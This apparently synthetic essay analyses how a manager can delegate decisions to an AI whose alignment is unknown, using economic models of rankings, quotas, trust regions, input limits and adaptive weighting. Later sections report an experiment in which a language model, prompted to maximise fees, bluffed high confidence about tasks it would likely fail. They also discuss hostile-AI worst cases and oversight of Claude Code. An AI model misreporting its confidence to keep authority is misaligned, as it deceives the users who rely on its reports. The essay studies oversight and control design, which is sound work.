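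The best algorithm puts a few of the promising purchases into the low group, which raises that group's chance to 27.3 per cent. Favourable evidence then raises the employee's estimate to exactly 60 per cent, and she approves. Decisions are now right 82 per cent of the time. Xu shows that whenever full information isn't ideal, the best algorithm is as informative as possible in one direction and withholds some information in the other, except in one borderline case where it should reveal nothing.

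This requires the company to know the employee's preferences and the quality of her evidence precisely. In the example, if the low group were at 27 per cent instead of 27.3, she would fall just short of approving. Xu also wonders whether people would notice that an algorithm was steering them and stop trusting it.

To check for the underlying problem, a company can estimate V for the employee and score her decisions by the company's own standard. This doesn't require guessing at anyone's preferences. In the example, her accuracy would jump from about 73 to 80 per cent as the prediction passed 27 per cent. If the company found such a jump in its records, it could stop showing her the low predictions and let her judge those purchases on her own evidence.

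## Delegating when the AI's alignment is unknown

A manager who has just bought an AI agent has no purchase log to estimate its bias from. She may not know the size or direction of the bias, and she may be unable to rule out that the AI is working against her.

### Rankings and quotas

Frankel's *Aligned Delegation* (2014) studies a principal who hands over many decisions without knowing the agent's preferences. One example is a school that can't tell whether a teacher is lenient, harsh or reluctant to fail anyone. The school can impose a strict grading curve that gives the top 10 per cent of students an A and the next 15 per cent an A-minus. The teacher then decides only how to rank the students, and any teacher who wants better students to get better grades will rank them honestly. Frankel calls this aligned delegation because every possible agent behaves as if it shared the principal's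 preferences.

The manager can do the same with purchases. She fixes a list of amounts and lets the AI decide which purchase gets which. For three purchases, the best list is $2,500, $5,000 and $7,500. For N purchases, the jth smallest amount is j/(N + 1) of $10,000, and an earlier version of the paper, Frankel (2011), gives the expected loss per purchase as

1/(6(N + 1)).

With 16 or more purchases, this loss is below the 0.01 lost by fully delegating to an AI that overspends by $1,000. With 100 purchases, the typical error is $406, however large the bias.

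If the bias is constant, the fixed $500,000 budget described earlier reduces the typical error further, to $289. But the AI that responded too weakly to the facts would spread that budget too evenly, and the typical error would be $1,936, whereas under a ranking it would still be $406. If the manager suspects both kinds of bias, she can fix the spread of the amounts as well as their total.

Giving the AI more freedom than a ranking allows would not improve the manager's worst-case result. Suppose she let it choose how many purchases get each amount. One of the AIs she can't rule out cares overwhelmingly about raising total spending. To do so, it would choose the same mix of amounts every time, whatever the purchases needed. She would do at least as well by choosing the best mix herself. A ranking therefore gives her the best possible result against the worst AI she considers possible, a property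 that economists call max-min optimality.

If purchases arrive one at a time, the AI can't rank them, but it can follow a quota, which is a list of amounts that it must use once each. For two purchases, the best list is $3,750 and $6,250. These amounts are closer together than the $3,333 and $6,667 used with a ranking, because the second purchase gets the remaining amount regardless of how much it needs. The quota captures 19 per cent of the possible gain from delegating, compared with 33 per cent for a ranking. Both shares approach 100 per cent as the number of purchases grows.

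All the agents Frankel considers agree with the principal that a greater need deserves a larger amount, but a hostile AI would reverse the ranking. With 100 purchases, the typical error would be $5,730, about twice the error from spending $5,000 every time. The manager would have to be about 75 per cent sure that the AI ranks honestly before using this list.

### Trusting an AI with every decision

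Herrmann and colleagues let the principal be uncertain about both the AI's beliefs and its values. If the AI shares her values, she should be willing to hand over every decision only if she *totally trusts* it. This means that whenever she learns that the AI expects some quantity X to be at least t, she expects the same:

E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every X and every t.

Here E_π is her own expectation and E(X) is the AI's. Herrmann and colleagues take this result from Dorst and colleagues (2021).

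Their theorem covers an AI whose values may differ from those of the person delegating to it. She should be willing to hand over every decision only if learning exactly what the AI believes and wants would lead her to agree with its preferences between actions. A single disagreement about two actions breaks this condition, because she might face a choice between just those two. The purchasing agent does not meet the condition, because it picks $6,000 when the only options are $5,000 and $6,000 and the right amount is $5,200. A manager whose purchases were all like this one should not delegate, although delegation cuts her loss by 88 per cent when every amount is available.

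Limiting the kind of decision makes the requirement much weaker. Suppose the principal will be offered a bet that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. She thinks the chance of rain is 50 per cent. The AI will estimate it at either 60 or 40 per cent, but she believes the AI is badly underconfident, and that rain is certain when its estimate is 60 per cent and impossible when it is 40. If the price is below 40 cents or above 60 cents, the AI makes the same choice she would have made alone. Between those prices, it buys the bet only when it is going to rain, so she gains by delegating. She therefore never loses by letting the AI decide, even though she would disagree with some of its choices. For example, if the price were 90 cents and she learned that the AI's estimate was 60 per cent, she would want to buy, but the AI would refuse.

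Herrmann and colleagues also consider an agent's *reach*, meaning the decisions it has access to. In one example, Alice can choose whether to open any of three boxes, worth an average of 0.67 each if she chooses well. Bob has the same beliefs and values but can also open two better boxes, which raises the average to 1.9. Alice could pay him a fee of 1 per box and still do better than she would alone. Likewise, an AI that finds suppliers the manager has never heard of may be worth using even if it overspends. Greater reach can also do harm if it exposes the manager to worse contracts than she could have signed herself.

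### The noisy expert

In another of their examples, Alice can open a box or leave it shut. Opening it yields −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and leaving it shut yields 0. On her own, she opens it, since that yields 2 on average.

Bob knows more than Alice because he can look in a different box and rule out one of the three values. But he is also biased. Opening the box is equally likely to be worth 4 more to him than to Alice or 3 less.

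| Value Bob rules out | Average of the other two | If his bias is +4 | If his bias is −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.5 | Opens | Opens |
| 3 | 1.5 | Opens | Leaves shut |
| 8 | −1 | Opens | Leaves shut |

With the +4 bias, Bob always opens the box, so Alice gets 24/12, the same as she would by herself. With the −3 bias, he opens it only when he has ruled out −5, which gives her 5.5/3, or 22/12. Delegating is therefore worth 23/12 on average, slightly less than deciding alone. Delegating to an unbiased Bob would be worth 28/12, so the average loss from his bias is slightly larger than the gain from his information.

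Herrmann and colleagues also conclude that Alice should not delegate, but they greatly overstate how much she would lose by it. They score each option by its losses minus its gains, so a lower score is better. In their table of the 12 equally likely cases, Bob's gains add up to 43, including two 5s for bad boxes that he rightly left shut. In the text, they leave out a 3 and an 8 and get a total of 32. This gives Bob a score of −11/12, against −24/12 for Alice. The difference is more than 1, but Alice would actually lose only 1/12 by delegating.

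Separately, the formal definition of the score counts missed gains twice. It counts a gain only when someone opens a good box, so leaving one shut already reduces the gains, but it also adds the missed amount to the losses. Bob's gains total 33 and his losses total 21 (10 from opening bad boxes and 11 from leaving good ones shut). His score is −12/12, although he earns Alice 23/12, because the 11 counts against him twice.

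Double counting can reverse the decision. If the bad value were −6, delegating would be worth 21/12 and deciding alone 20/12, so Alice should delegate. But the score would still favour deciding alone, by −20/12 to −10/12. Comparing average payoffs directly avoids the problem.

In the purchasing example, the manager can average the expected loss over the kinds of AI she thinks she might have, weighting each by its probability. A hostile AI with full discretion would spend $0 or $10,000, whichever was further from the right amount, for an expected loss of 7/12. If she thinks the AI probably overspends by $1,000 but might be hostile, full delegation has a lower expected loss than always spending $5,000 as long as the chance of hostility is below about 13 per cent.

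### Following moderate advice and clipping the rest

A manager who keeps the final decision can protect herself better than this. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) study an adviser that reports truthfully with a known *alignment probability* and otherwise might say anything. The person it advises wants the best guarantee, so she plans for the false reports that would hurt her most. They stress that she does this because she cannot rule anything out, not necessarily because she expects malice.

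They prove that her best rule always amounts to choosing a *trust region*. She takes moderate reports, which fall inside the region, at face value. When a report is extreme enough to fall outside, she acts instead on the nearest report inside, meaning the one that would be best for her to act on if the original report were true.

In the purchasing example, suppose an aligned AI recommends exactly the right amount. With p as the alignment probability, the most that the manager should spend, on the scale from 0 to 1, is

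[(1 + p) − √(1 + p − 2p²)]/(2p),

and the least is 1 minus this. The typical errors below assume that a misaligned AI does as much damage as it can.

| Alignment probability | Recommendations she follows exactly | Typical error if she follows everything | Typical error if she clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | None (she spends $5,000) | $5,401 or more | $2,887 |
| 60% | $4,484 to $5,516 | $4,830 | $2,842 |
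| 75% | $3,604 to $6,396 | $3,819 | $2,580 |
| 90% | $2,384 to $7,616 | $2,415 | $1,907 |
| 99% | $821 to $9,179 | $764 | $710 |

The upper limit equals the average right amount among purchases for which the AI recommends at least that limit. If the AI has a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, the limit is $7,616. An aligned AI's recommendations above the limit average $8,808. A hostile AI recommends that much when the right amount is below $5,000, and the right amount for those purchases averages $2,500. About 81 per cent of the recommendations above the limit come from an aligned AI, so the right amount across all of them averages $7,616.

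The manager therefore doesn't have to commit to the rule, whereas she did have to commit to not correcting a biased AI's spending. If she expects a hostile AI to spread its false reports in the right proportions, she would choose $7,616 after a recommendation of $9,500 anyway. Dworczak and Smolin prove that such an equilibrium exists whenever there are finitely many possible reports and finitely many possible pieces of evidence the person could have.

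A decision-maker who clips the AI's reported probabilities can still reach a confident conclusion by using other evidence. Suppose she wants to know whether staff will use a product, and she trusts reported probabilities only between 24 and 76 per cent. If the AI reports 95 per cent, she starts from 76. If a staff survey that is right 80 per cent of the time also indicates that staff will use the product, her estimate rises to 93 per cent. Dworczak and Smolin suggest the same procedure for an AI that reads medical scans. A hospital would use the AI's middling probabilities as they are, but would need other evidence, such as a follow-up test, before treating a diagnosis as nearly certain.

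The trust region need not be symmetrical, because it extends further towards beliefs at which a small change in information has little effect on her decision. If failing to buy a product that staff need led to larger losses, she would already be buying more at moderate probabilities. A false report of a high probability would then change her decision less, so she could trust higher reports.

Many decisions have only two options, and then there is usually nothing to clip: she should trust either every report or none. Suppose that approving all the purchases an honest AI would favour brings in 3, and approving all those it would oppose loses 1. Without advice, she approves everything and gets 2. If she follows the AI, she gets 3 if it is aligned and −1 if it is hostile. Following it is better if its alignment probability is above 75 per cent. In general, with gains G and losses L, the threshold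 is

max(G, L)/(G + L),

which is never below one half.

### Why more possible answers make advice safer

One half is also the threshold when the unknown fact has only two possible values, however many actions are available. Suppose an AI knows whether a product is needed and is aligned with a probability of exactly 50 per cent. If a hostile AI always says the opposite of the truth, each report is equally likely whether or not the product is needed, so the manager learns nothing from it. If alignment is less likely than that, the manager could counter constant lying by doing the opposite of what the AI said. A hostile AI can prevent this by telling the truth just often enough to keep its reports uninformative.

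When there are more possible values, a hostile AI has to spread its lies across more wrong ones. Suppose exactly one of ten suppliers is right, each is equally likely to be, and the AI knows which. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the AI is aligned, a hostile version can do no better than to name a wrong supplier at random. The supplier it names is then right 20 per cent of the time, and each of the others about 9 per cent. A manager who follows the advice doubles her chance of picking correctly, from 10 to 20 per cent. The advice becomes useless only when the probability of alignment falls to 10 per cent, because the named supplier is then no more likely to be right than any other.

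Dworczak and Smolin prove that with N possible states, the threshold always lies between 1/N and one half, depending on what the adviser knows. The purchasing example has a vast number of possible right amounts, but its threshold is one half because the manager has a squared loss. She cares only about whether the amount is higher or lower, and by how much, so a hostile AI needs to mislead her in only one dimension.

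A low threshold also means only that the advice would help with at least one decision. If a buyer gains 1 from the right supplier, loses 1 from a wrong one and gets 0 from buying nothing, she should ignore an AI that is right 20 per cent of the time.

### Limiting what the AI can see

In the June 2026 version of *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang let the AI make the decisions. Their main example is a hospital deciding whom to treat. Treating a patient who benefits is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The hospital knows what share of each group would benefit but not which patients. As safeguards, it can set the share of the group that the AI must treat (a treatment-rate quota) and limit the AI's inputs, which restricts how well the AI can tell patients apart.

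They rate each arrangement by a weighted average of its best and worst cases. In the best case, the AI is aligned and the data are as informative as the limits allow. In the worst case, the AI is hostile and the data help it do harm.

Take a group of 180 patients, of whom 80 would benefit, a success rate of 4/9. The hospital puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case. If it lets the AI see everything and sets a quota of 80, an aligned AI treats exactly the right patients, for a payoff of 80. A hostile AI treats 80 of the 100 who would be harmed, for −80. (Without the quota, it could have treated all 100.) Per patient, the weighted average is

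5/8 × (−4/9) + 3/8 × 4/9 = −1/9.

The hospital would do better to treat nobody, which gives a payoff of 0. Changing the quota doesn't help. When the AI has full information, each unit of best-case gain comes with one unit of worst-case loss, so a hospital that puts more than half the weight on the worst case should not rely on the AI at all.

Limits on the inputs improve this exchange. Suppose the AI's data can identify some patients who are certain to benefit, but can never single out patients whose chance of benefiting is below one third. At best, the data then split the group into 30 patients who will all benefit and 150 of whom 50 will. The hospital sets a quota of 30. An aligned AI treats the 30 certain cases, for a payoff of 30. A hostile AI treats 30 of the others, of whom 10 benefit and 20 don't, for −10. The weighted average per patient is now

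5/8 × (−1/18) + 3/8 × 1/6 = 1/36,

which is better than treating nobody.

Fudenberg and Liang prove that this is the best the hospital can do. If s is the success rate, below one half, and w is the weight on the worst case, the ideal lower limit is

1 − √((1 − s)/(2w)),

or 1/3 in the example. For a group with a success rate above one half, the hospital would otherwise treat everyone, so the AI's job is to decide whom to leave out. The hospital should then let it identify patients who are certain to be harmed, but limit how well it can identify those who are certain to benefit.

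The best- and worst-case payoffs of all the sensible arrangements form the paper's "risk-reward frontier". At one end, the hospital ignores the AI and both payoffs are the same. As the hospital puts less weight on the worst case, it loosens the limits, accepting a lower worst-case payoff in exchange for a higher best-case payoff. In the example, it removes the limits completely once the weight falls to 28 per cent.

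### Which groups to start with

The hospital should rely on the AI first for groups whose success rate is close to one half, where treating a patient at random does neither good nor harm on average. Fudenberg and Liang give an example with three age groups.

| Age group | Share who would benefit | Most that the AI can gain per unit of possible harm | Rely on the AI if the weight on the worst case is below |
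|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | 9 | 90% |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | 2.5 | 71% |
| 75+ | 1/10 | 1.25 | 56% |

The third column explains the order. In the youngest group, the hospital can restrict the data until a hostile AI can do little worse than pick patients at random. A random patient benefits with probability 4/9 and is harmed with probability 5/9, for an average loss of 1/9. An aligned AI that finds a patient who is certain to benefit gains 1, nine times the size of that loss. In the oldest group, even a random patient has a 90 per cent chance of being harmed, so a hostile AI can cause an average loss of 0.8 however much the hospital restricts the data. In the middle group, the harm comes from leaving out a patient who would probably have benefited, for an average loss of 0.4.

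If being harmed by a treatment were worse than missing a beneficial one, the break-even success rate would be above one half. The hospital would again start with groups near that rate, after adjusting for how far each group's success rate can move.

A company could use the same order for purchase requests. It should try the AI first on the kinds of request that its staff approve about half the time, as long as a mistaken approval and a mistaken refusal cost about the same. If staff refuse nine requests in ten, a hostile AI could easily fill an approval quota with bad requests.

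### What each approach requires

The three recent approaches protect the principal in different ways, and each depends on something that she may not have.

| | Who makes the final choice | Main recommendation | What the principal has to know or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herrmann and colleagues | The AI | Delegate the kinds of decision where its expected payoff is higher | How likely each combination of beliefs and values is |
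| Dworczak and Smolin | The human | Follow moderate reports and clip extreme ones | The alignment probability, and how often an honest AI would make each report |
| *Friend or Foe* | The AI, within a quota | Limit what its inputs reveal in one direction | Each group's success rate, and how informative the inputs can be |

Herrmann and colleagues' approach requires the most detailed beliefs, because the manager must judge how likely the AI is to have each possible set of values. The manager may have no good way to do this for a new AI. But the approach doesn't treat every flaw in the AI as hostility.

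Dworczak and Smolin's rule uses only one probability to describe the AI's alignment, but a person must make each decision, so the problem of attention from the earlier studies of oversight applies here too. Software could do the clipping, because the limits are fixed in advance, but then nobody would add the human evidence that can justify an extreme decision.

The controls in *Friend or Foe* don't require anyone to check individual decisions. An auditor can count how many patients an AI treated without knowing whether it chose the right ones. Controlling what the inputs reveal is harder. Fudenberg and Liang assume the hospital can choose any limits it likes, and leave open how to work them out for real data. A capable AI might learn more from a medical image than the hospital realises, and a misjudged limit gives less protection than the formula implies.

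The two worst-case approaches treat confident judgments differently because only the hospital's AI has a quota. Dworczak and Smolin clip confident reports in both directions. Without a quota, a hostile adviser can falsely claim near-certainty as often as it likes, so the decision-maker has to give its claims less weight. The hospital can let its AI identify patients who are certain to benefit, since a hostile AI with a quota of 30 gets only 30 places however confident it claims to be. Such an AI does the most harm when it knows which patients would suffer, so the hospital limits that knowledge.

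### Is a hostile AI the right worst case?

The purchasing agent that always overspends by $1,000 is not strictly aligned. If the manager treated it as misaligned and planned for the worst, she would ignore it and spend $5,000 every time. This precaution would raise her typical error from $1,000 to $2,887, and she would lose most of the benefit the AI can offer.

Input limits can be just as wasteful. If the hospital's AI is biased only towards treating too many people, a quota of 80 completely solves the problem, because once the number is fixed, the AI has no reason to pick the wrong patients. It can see everything and earns the full 80, whereas the limits that protect against hostility would reduce that to 30. Frankel's rankings and quotas handle a bias towards overtreatment well, but they would not help if the AI favoured patients whose treatment earned its vendor more, because it could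 fill the quota with them.

Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment to future work, and suggest modelling the AI's objective as a mixture of the designer's payoff and some other objective. The AI's behaviour depends heavily on what that other objective is. If it is the exact opposite of the designer's payoff, the AI behaves perfectly until the opposing objective has more weight than the designer's payoff, and then becomes fully hostile. If it is a preference for spending, the damage grows gradually as its weight increases.

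Hostility is a better approximation when a decision has many aspects and the AI optimizes hard for an objective that omits some of them, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. An AI that ignores data security could choose contracts almost as bad as those a saboteur would pick, without intending harm. Full hostility is a much less natural description of a flawed AI when the decision is a single amount between $0 and $10,000 and the AI aims for a particular figure.

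The manager can combine the two assumptions. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that the AI overspends by $1,000 and does nothing worse, but fears that it is otherwise hostile. The best spending range to allow it is $2,550 to $7,450. If she were instead 90 per cent sure that it was perfectly aligned, the best range would be nearly the same, at $2,384 to $7,616. The $1,000 bias raises her worst-case typical error only from $1,907 to $2,023. She therefore needs to estimate the probability that the AI's objective is close enough to her own, which is much easier to defend than a claim that the AI is perfect.

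Limits like these also do little harm if the AI is not hostile. If it only overspends by $1,000, the $2,550 to $7,450 range raises the manager's typical error from $1,000 to $1,263. If it is hostile, the range reduces her typical error from $7,638 to $5,157. That is still a much larger error than she would make deciding alone, so a manager who thinks hostility is at all likely needs evidence about the AI as well as limits on it.

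## Widening or withdrawing authority as experience accumulates

The arrangements so far set the AI's authority once. A manager who has many purchases to make can instead give the AI a little authority at first and adjust it as the results come in.

### Learning by delegating

Herrmann and colleagues suggest treating repeated delegation as a multi-armed bandit, a problem of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. In each round, the principal either decides for herself or delegates, and sees the payoff only for the option she picked. If she always chooses the option with the better average so far, one unlucky purchase by the AI can stop her from ever delegating again, because she will never collect the evidence that would correct her impression.

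The Upper Confidence Bound algorithm avoids this trap by adding an allowance to each option's average, with a larger allowance for options she has tried less. In preliminary simulations by Herrmann and colleagues, the algorithm settled on the better choice. They call this unsurprising because each option in their set-up has a fixed expected payoff.

Suppose the experienced buyer tries the version of the purchasing agent that makes $600 random errors on top of its bias. Her expected loss is about twice as large when the AI decides as when she does, but losses vary so much between purchases that she would need about 19 purchases decided each way before the difference was clearly more than chance.

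A person deciding whether to let an AI control spending can learn at lower cost if she later finds out the right amount to spend, regardless of who decided. She makes the purchases while the AI records what it would have spent, an arrangement engineers call shadow mode. She can then use each purchase to compare her own judgment with the AI's, and the AI's mistakes cost her nothing.

Trial and error fails when a single error could ruin the company. Suppose one contract in 1,000 would do so. There is a 90 per cent chance that the first 100 contracts include no such case, and the AI's average would then look excellent. The manager would need about 3,000 contracts without a disaster to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. If the disaster happened, the company could not apply the lesson to later purchases because it would not be making any. Herrmann and colleagues accept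 that learning by experience helps less as the stakes rise. For one-off or high-impact decisions, they prefer to calculate from what the principal already believes about the AI.

### A weight that moves with the evidence

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, replaces the choice between deciding and delegating with a weight α. The organisation already has a reference recommendation from a process it has validated, and it acts on

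α × (AI's recommendation) + (1 − α) × (reference recommendation).

Combining the human's and the AI's estimates can be more accurate than using either alone. If the experienced buyer gives the purchasing agent's figure a weight of 39 per cent and her own 61 per cent, her typical error falls to $625, compared with $800 alone and $1,000 under full delegation, because the weighting reduces both her random errors and the AI's constant bias. But this works only if the AI doesn't adjust its figure to offset the weighting. An AI that foresaw the 39 per cent weight would add about $2,560 instead of $1,000, and her typical error would be $1,113.

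Dixon's policy chooses α from the organisation's beliefs about a hidden state. In the main application this is the condition of a financial market, but it could also be whether the AI is currently reliable. Let b_t(i) be the probability of state i after period t. (This b is a belief, not the bias.) The organisation updates it in two steps:

Π_t = Pᵀb_{t−1}

b_t(i) = q_t(i)Π_t(i) / Σ_j q_t(j)Π_t(j).

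P holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and q_t is the new evidence. Suppose the manager is 80 per cent sure that the AI is reliable, and each month there is a 5 per cent chance that it switches from reliable to unreliable or back. Allowing for a switch lowers her belief to 77 per cent before she sees the month's results. If the month's purchases are three times as likely to come from a reliable AI as from an unreliable one, her belief rises to 91 per cent. If the reverse is true, it falls to 53 per cent. Because she allows for a switch every month, she can never become permanently certain, which suits a product that its vendor keeps updating.

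The policy also uses a measure called Belief-at-Risk. It combines how uncertain the belief is, how far it has just moved, and how much harm the likely states would do. In the bad month above, the belief is almost as uncertain as it can be and has moved sharply, so Belief-at-Risk rises on both counts. The organisation then chooses α to maximise

expected value − λ₁ × (operational risk) − λ₂ × α × (Belief-at-Risk) − λ₃ × (distance from the reference)² − λ₄ × (cost of intervening),

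plus the discounted value of the position this leaves it in next period. The λs express how cautious the organisation is.

Dixon presents this as an alternative to fixed confidence thresholds, but it implies a threshold of its own. In a single purchase with squared losses, and leaving aside operational risk and intervention costs, the AI should get some weight only if

λ₂ × (Belief-at-Risk) < 2σ_H²,

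where σ_H² is the manager's own error variance. The limit is 0.0128 for the experienced buyer and 0.167 for a manager who knows nothing. As in the basic rule, someone with less knowledge should put up with a more doubtful AI.

Dixon tested the policy against five simpler ones: a constant weight, a confidence threshold, a weight based only on past reliability, automatic shrinkage towards the reference, and rules modelled on American banking regulators' guidance. All six used the same beliefs and information. Dixon's policy scored highest when the AI was fragile, improving or good, while shrinkage did best when the AI was persistently poor. The policy is built to maximise the same objective used to score it, so its wins are weaker evidence than they seem. Dixon describes the policy's investment performance in a replay of historical markets only as competitive.

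For a biased AI, the source of q_t is a more serious problem. Dixon separates the AI's stated confidence from its validated reliability, but updates the belief using the AI's own output. An AI that benefits from authority could supply steady, one-sided evidence, which would make the belief look settled and lower Belief-at-Risk. The manager can avoid this by taking q_t from her purchase log.

### When being trusted pays

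Bandit algorithms and Dixon's filter both treat the AI's behaviour as something to discover. But if the AI or its vendor earns more when people delegate, the AI may choose its reports partly for their effect on its reputation. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) model this in *The Confidence Game*.

A user faces one task in each of two rounds. If she does the task herself, she always succeeds, but it takes effort worth 0.5. She can instead delegate it to an AI for a fee of 0.1, but the AI may fail. Success is worth 1, so she should delegate if the AI's chance of success is above 60 per cent. The AI privately learns whether the task is easy, with an 85 per cent chance of success, or hard, with a 15 per cent chance. It then reports high or low confidence. It earns the fee whenever she delegates, even if it fails.

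The user does not know whether the AI is honest, always reporting the truth, or strategic, reporting whatever earns the most fees. She also does not know whether it is able, in which case 80 per cent of its tasks are easy, or less able, in which case 20 per cent are. She must delegate to see whether it succeeds.

Suppose she thinks honesty and ability are each 50 per cent likely. Even if strategic AIs always claimed high confidence, two-thirds of the high-confidence reports would still come from easy tasks. The chance of success after such a report would be 62 per cent, just enough for her to delegate.

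### Why honest reporting unravels

Arghal and colleagues prove that there is no equilibrium in which the strategic AI reports truthfully. In the last round, a user who believed every report would delegate after a high one, so an AI with a hard task could collect the fee by claiming high confidence. There would be no later round in which the user could penalize it for the false report.

Concern for its reputation does not keep a strategic AI honest in the first round. Suppose the user expects the truth. She then takes a high report as proof that the task was easy, so if the AI fails, she blames bad luck and her opinion of it doesn't change. A low report, which admits that the task is hard, lowers her opinion because able AIs get fewer hard tasks. With the 50 per cent beliefs, she would think the AI 20 per cent likely to be able after a low report, and would refuse to delegate next time whatever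 it reported. After a high report, she would think it 80 per cent likely to be able and would still be willing to delegate. A strategic AI with a hard task therefore earns two fees by bluffing and none by telling the truth.

The proof assumes that if several equilibria are possible in the last round, the two sides do not settle on one that is worse for both. Without this assumption, truthful reporting is possible in the first round, but only where the AI is exactly indifferent between its reports. The user also cannot make payment depend on success. A user who could refuse to pay for failures would be in a stronger position.

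How much the AI bluffs depends on how well its reputation would survive being caught. Let δ be the weight it puts on the first fee and 1 − δ the weight on the second. If the user would still trust it after a failure, it bluffs on every hard task. If one failure would end her trust, a bluff gains δ now and loses 1 − δ later with probability 0.85, so it always bluffs when

δ > 0.85(1 − δ), or δ > 0.46.

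A more patient AI bluffs only some of the time. With the 50 per cent beliefs, it bluffs on about 65 per cent of hard tasks. At that rate, admitting that a task is hard is just enough evidence of honesty to make the user willing to delegate in the next round. The AI may also hide easy tasks, but only if the user thinks that fewer than half of AIs are honest.

### How a language model reported its confidence

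Arghal and colleagues then tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, in the AI's role. They told it its true chance of success, so misjudging its ability could not explain any overconfidence it reported. Across 100 combinations of user beliefs and δ, it reported high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it was told it would probably fail and on 98 per cent of easy tasks.

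The AI agent bluffed less than the theory predicts. Where the only equilibrium was to bluff on every hard task, it bluffed on 72 per cent of them. When it had to estimate its payoffs in situations where the user was certain to delegate after a high report, it put the chance of delegation at 68 per cent on average.

In another test, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and estimated its chance of being right. It answered each question twice, once normally and once as a player in the game.

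| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Correct answers | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Correct when it stated at least 90% confidence | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The last row matters most to a manager because it shows a stated confidence of 90 per cent or more corresponded to a different success rate once the model had an incentive to get the work. She therefore can't assume that an AI's calibration on a benchmark will hold in a product that earns money when she delegates to it.

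Arghal and colleagues calculated that a user who believed every report would lose, because of the model's bluffing, 68 per cent of what she would have gained by delegating to an honest AI. Of that loss, 71 per cent came from information that bluffing removed from the reports. Even a user who knew exactly how often AIs bluff, and how many were honest and able, would therefore lose about 48 per cent of the gains. These figures assume that every strategic AI bluffs whenever it can in the second round. The experiment did not test that assumption, and about two-thirds of the trusting user's loss arises in that round.

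### Would a deployed AI do this?

The prompt told the model that it was strategic and should maximise its fees, which no ordinary product does. The 56 per cent is therefore how often one model bluffed when given a motive, and is not an estimate for deployed systems. The rate also varied with the wording, from 62 to 86 per cent across four other versions of the prompt.

Arghal and colleagues reply that the motive can arise without anyone designing it, citing evidence that training on human feedback can make models sycophantic or manipulative. That evidence makes the motive plausible, but it doesn't establish that the motive is as strong as a direct instruction. In the mathematics test, half of the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy in the game was already there when it answered plainly, so much of the overconfidence that users encounter may not be strategic.

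According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), however, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. An AI that bluffed to keep work would have little reason to do this. But these pauses come after the user has handed over the task, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be pausing at the right moments.

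In the Confidence Game, a bluffing AI is protected because a user who does the task herself learns nothing about the AI. The manager can also remove this protection by running the AI in shadow mode, which shows her how it would have done on every purchase, including those it declined. An AI in its last round would still gain by bluffing, so she should judge its confidence by its record, for example by checking how many of the purchases on which it stated 90 per cent confidence turned out well.

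### Future discretion as a reward

A principal who can't pay an agent for restraint might offer it more freedom later. In *Repeated Delegation* (Lipnowski and Ramos, 2020), a biased agent assesses a stream of projects, and the principal rewards its restraint by letting the agent go ahead with some bad projects later.

For example, suppose the AI finds one possible upgrade in each of two months, and each is equally likely to be good or poor. A good one is worth 3 to the AI and 1 to the company after costs. A poor one is worth 1 to the AI and −1 to the company. If the AI can buy every month, it always does, and the company gains nothing on average. Now suppose the manager allows only one upgrade over the two months. If the first is good, the AI buys it. If it is poor, the AI can take 1 now or wait for an upgrade worth 2 on average. It waits if it values next month's payoff at more than half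 of this month's, and the company then gains 0.5 on average. Half of the upgrades it buys after waiting are poor, but the manager has to allow them because they are part of the AI's reward for waiting.

*Power Dynamics in Organizations* (Li, Matouschek and Powell, 2017) also models a principal who rewards a biased agent with promises of future power, and shows how keeping those promises can restrict what the organisation can do later.

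The promise of more discretion affects an AI only if its behaviour depends on what it will be allowed to do in future. Many deployed agents retain little between sessions, and a promise about next year doesn't change a model whose parameters are fixed. A model can respond to a future stake if told about it. In the experiment by Arghal and colleagues, raising the weight on the current fee from 45 to 65 per cent increased bluffing from about 55 to 72 per cent in situations where the user was willing to trust the model. The promise may have more effect on the vendor, which wants the contract renewed and can retrain the model.

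If an AI values future discretion, its good record is harder to interpret, because an AI that shares the manager's aims and one that is waiting for more authority will both behave well while their authority is small. A fixed budget for upgrades that the AI considers together gives the manager much of the same benefit without relying on the AI's desire for future discretion.

### How users change their oversight

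Users of Claude Code give the agent more authority as they gain experience. In data that Anthropic published in February 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions.

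Anthropic interprets this as a change in the style of oversight, from approving each step to watching and intervening. The data are consistent with this, but also with less reassuring explanations. Approval was the default setting, so some users may have taken time to switch it off. Someone who has stopped approving actions can only object by interrupting, so interruptions would rise even if attention stayed the same. Experienced users may take on harder tasks. People who had bad results may have left before their 750th session, which would make those who remained look more trusting. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), and the data don't show how many serious errors users caught.

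Trust seems to have grown more steadily than the models improved. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1 per cent of uninterrupted stretches of work went from under 25 minutes to over 45, and they did not jump when a new model came out. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. More success with fewer interventions is a better reason to widen authority than habit, although Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

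New users no longer start from step-by-step approval, because Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on most plans. Auto mode does withdraw authority from the agent after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and goes back to asking the user. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions, as in Anthropic's earlier test, a session of 1,000 such actions would produce about four blocks. Twenty blocks in such a session would almost never happen by chance, so they suggest that the agent is attempting something unusual.

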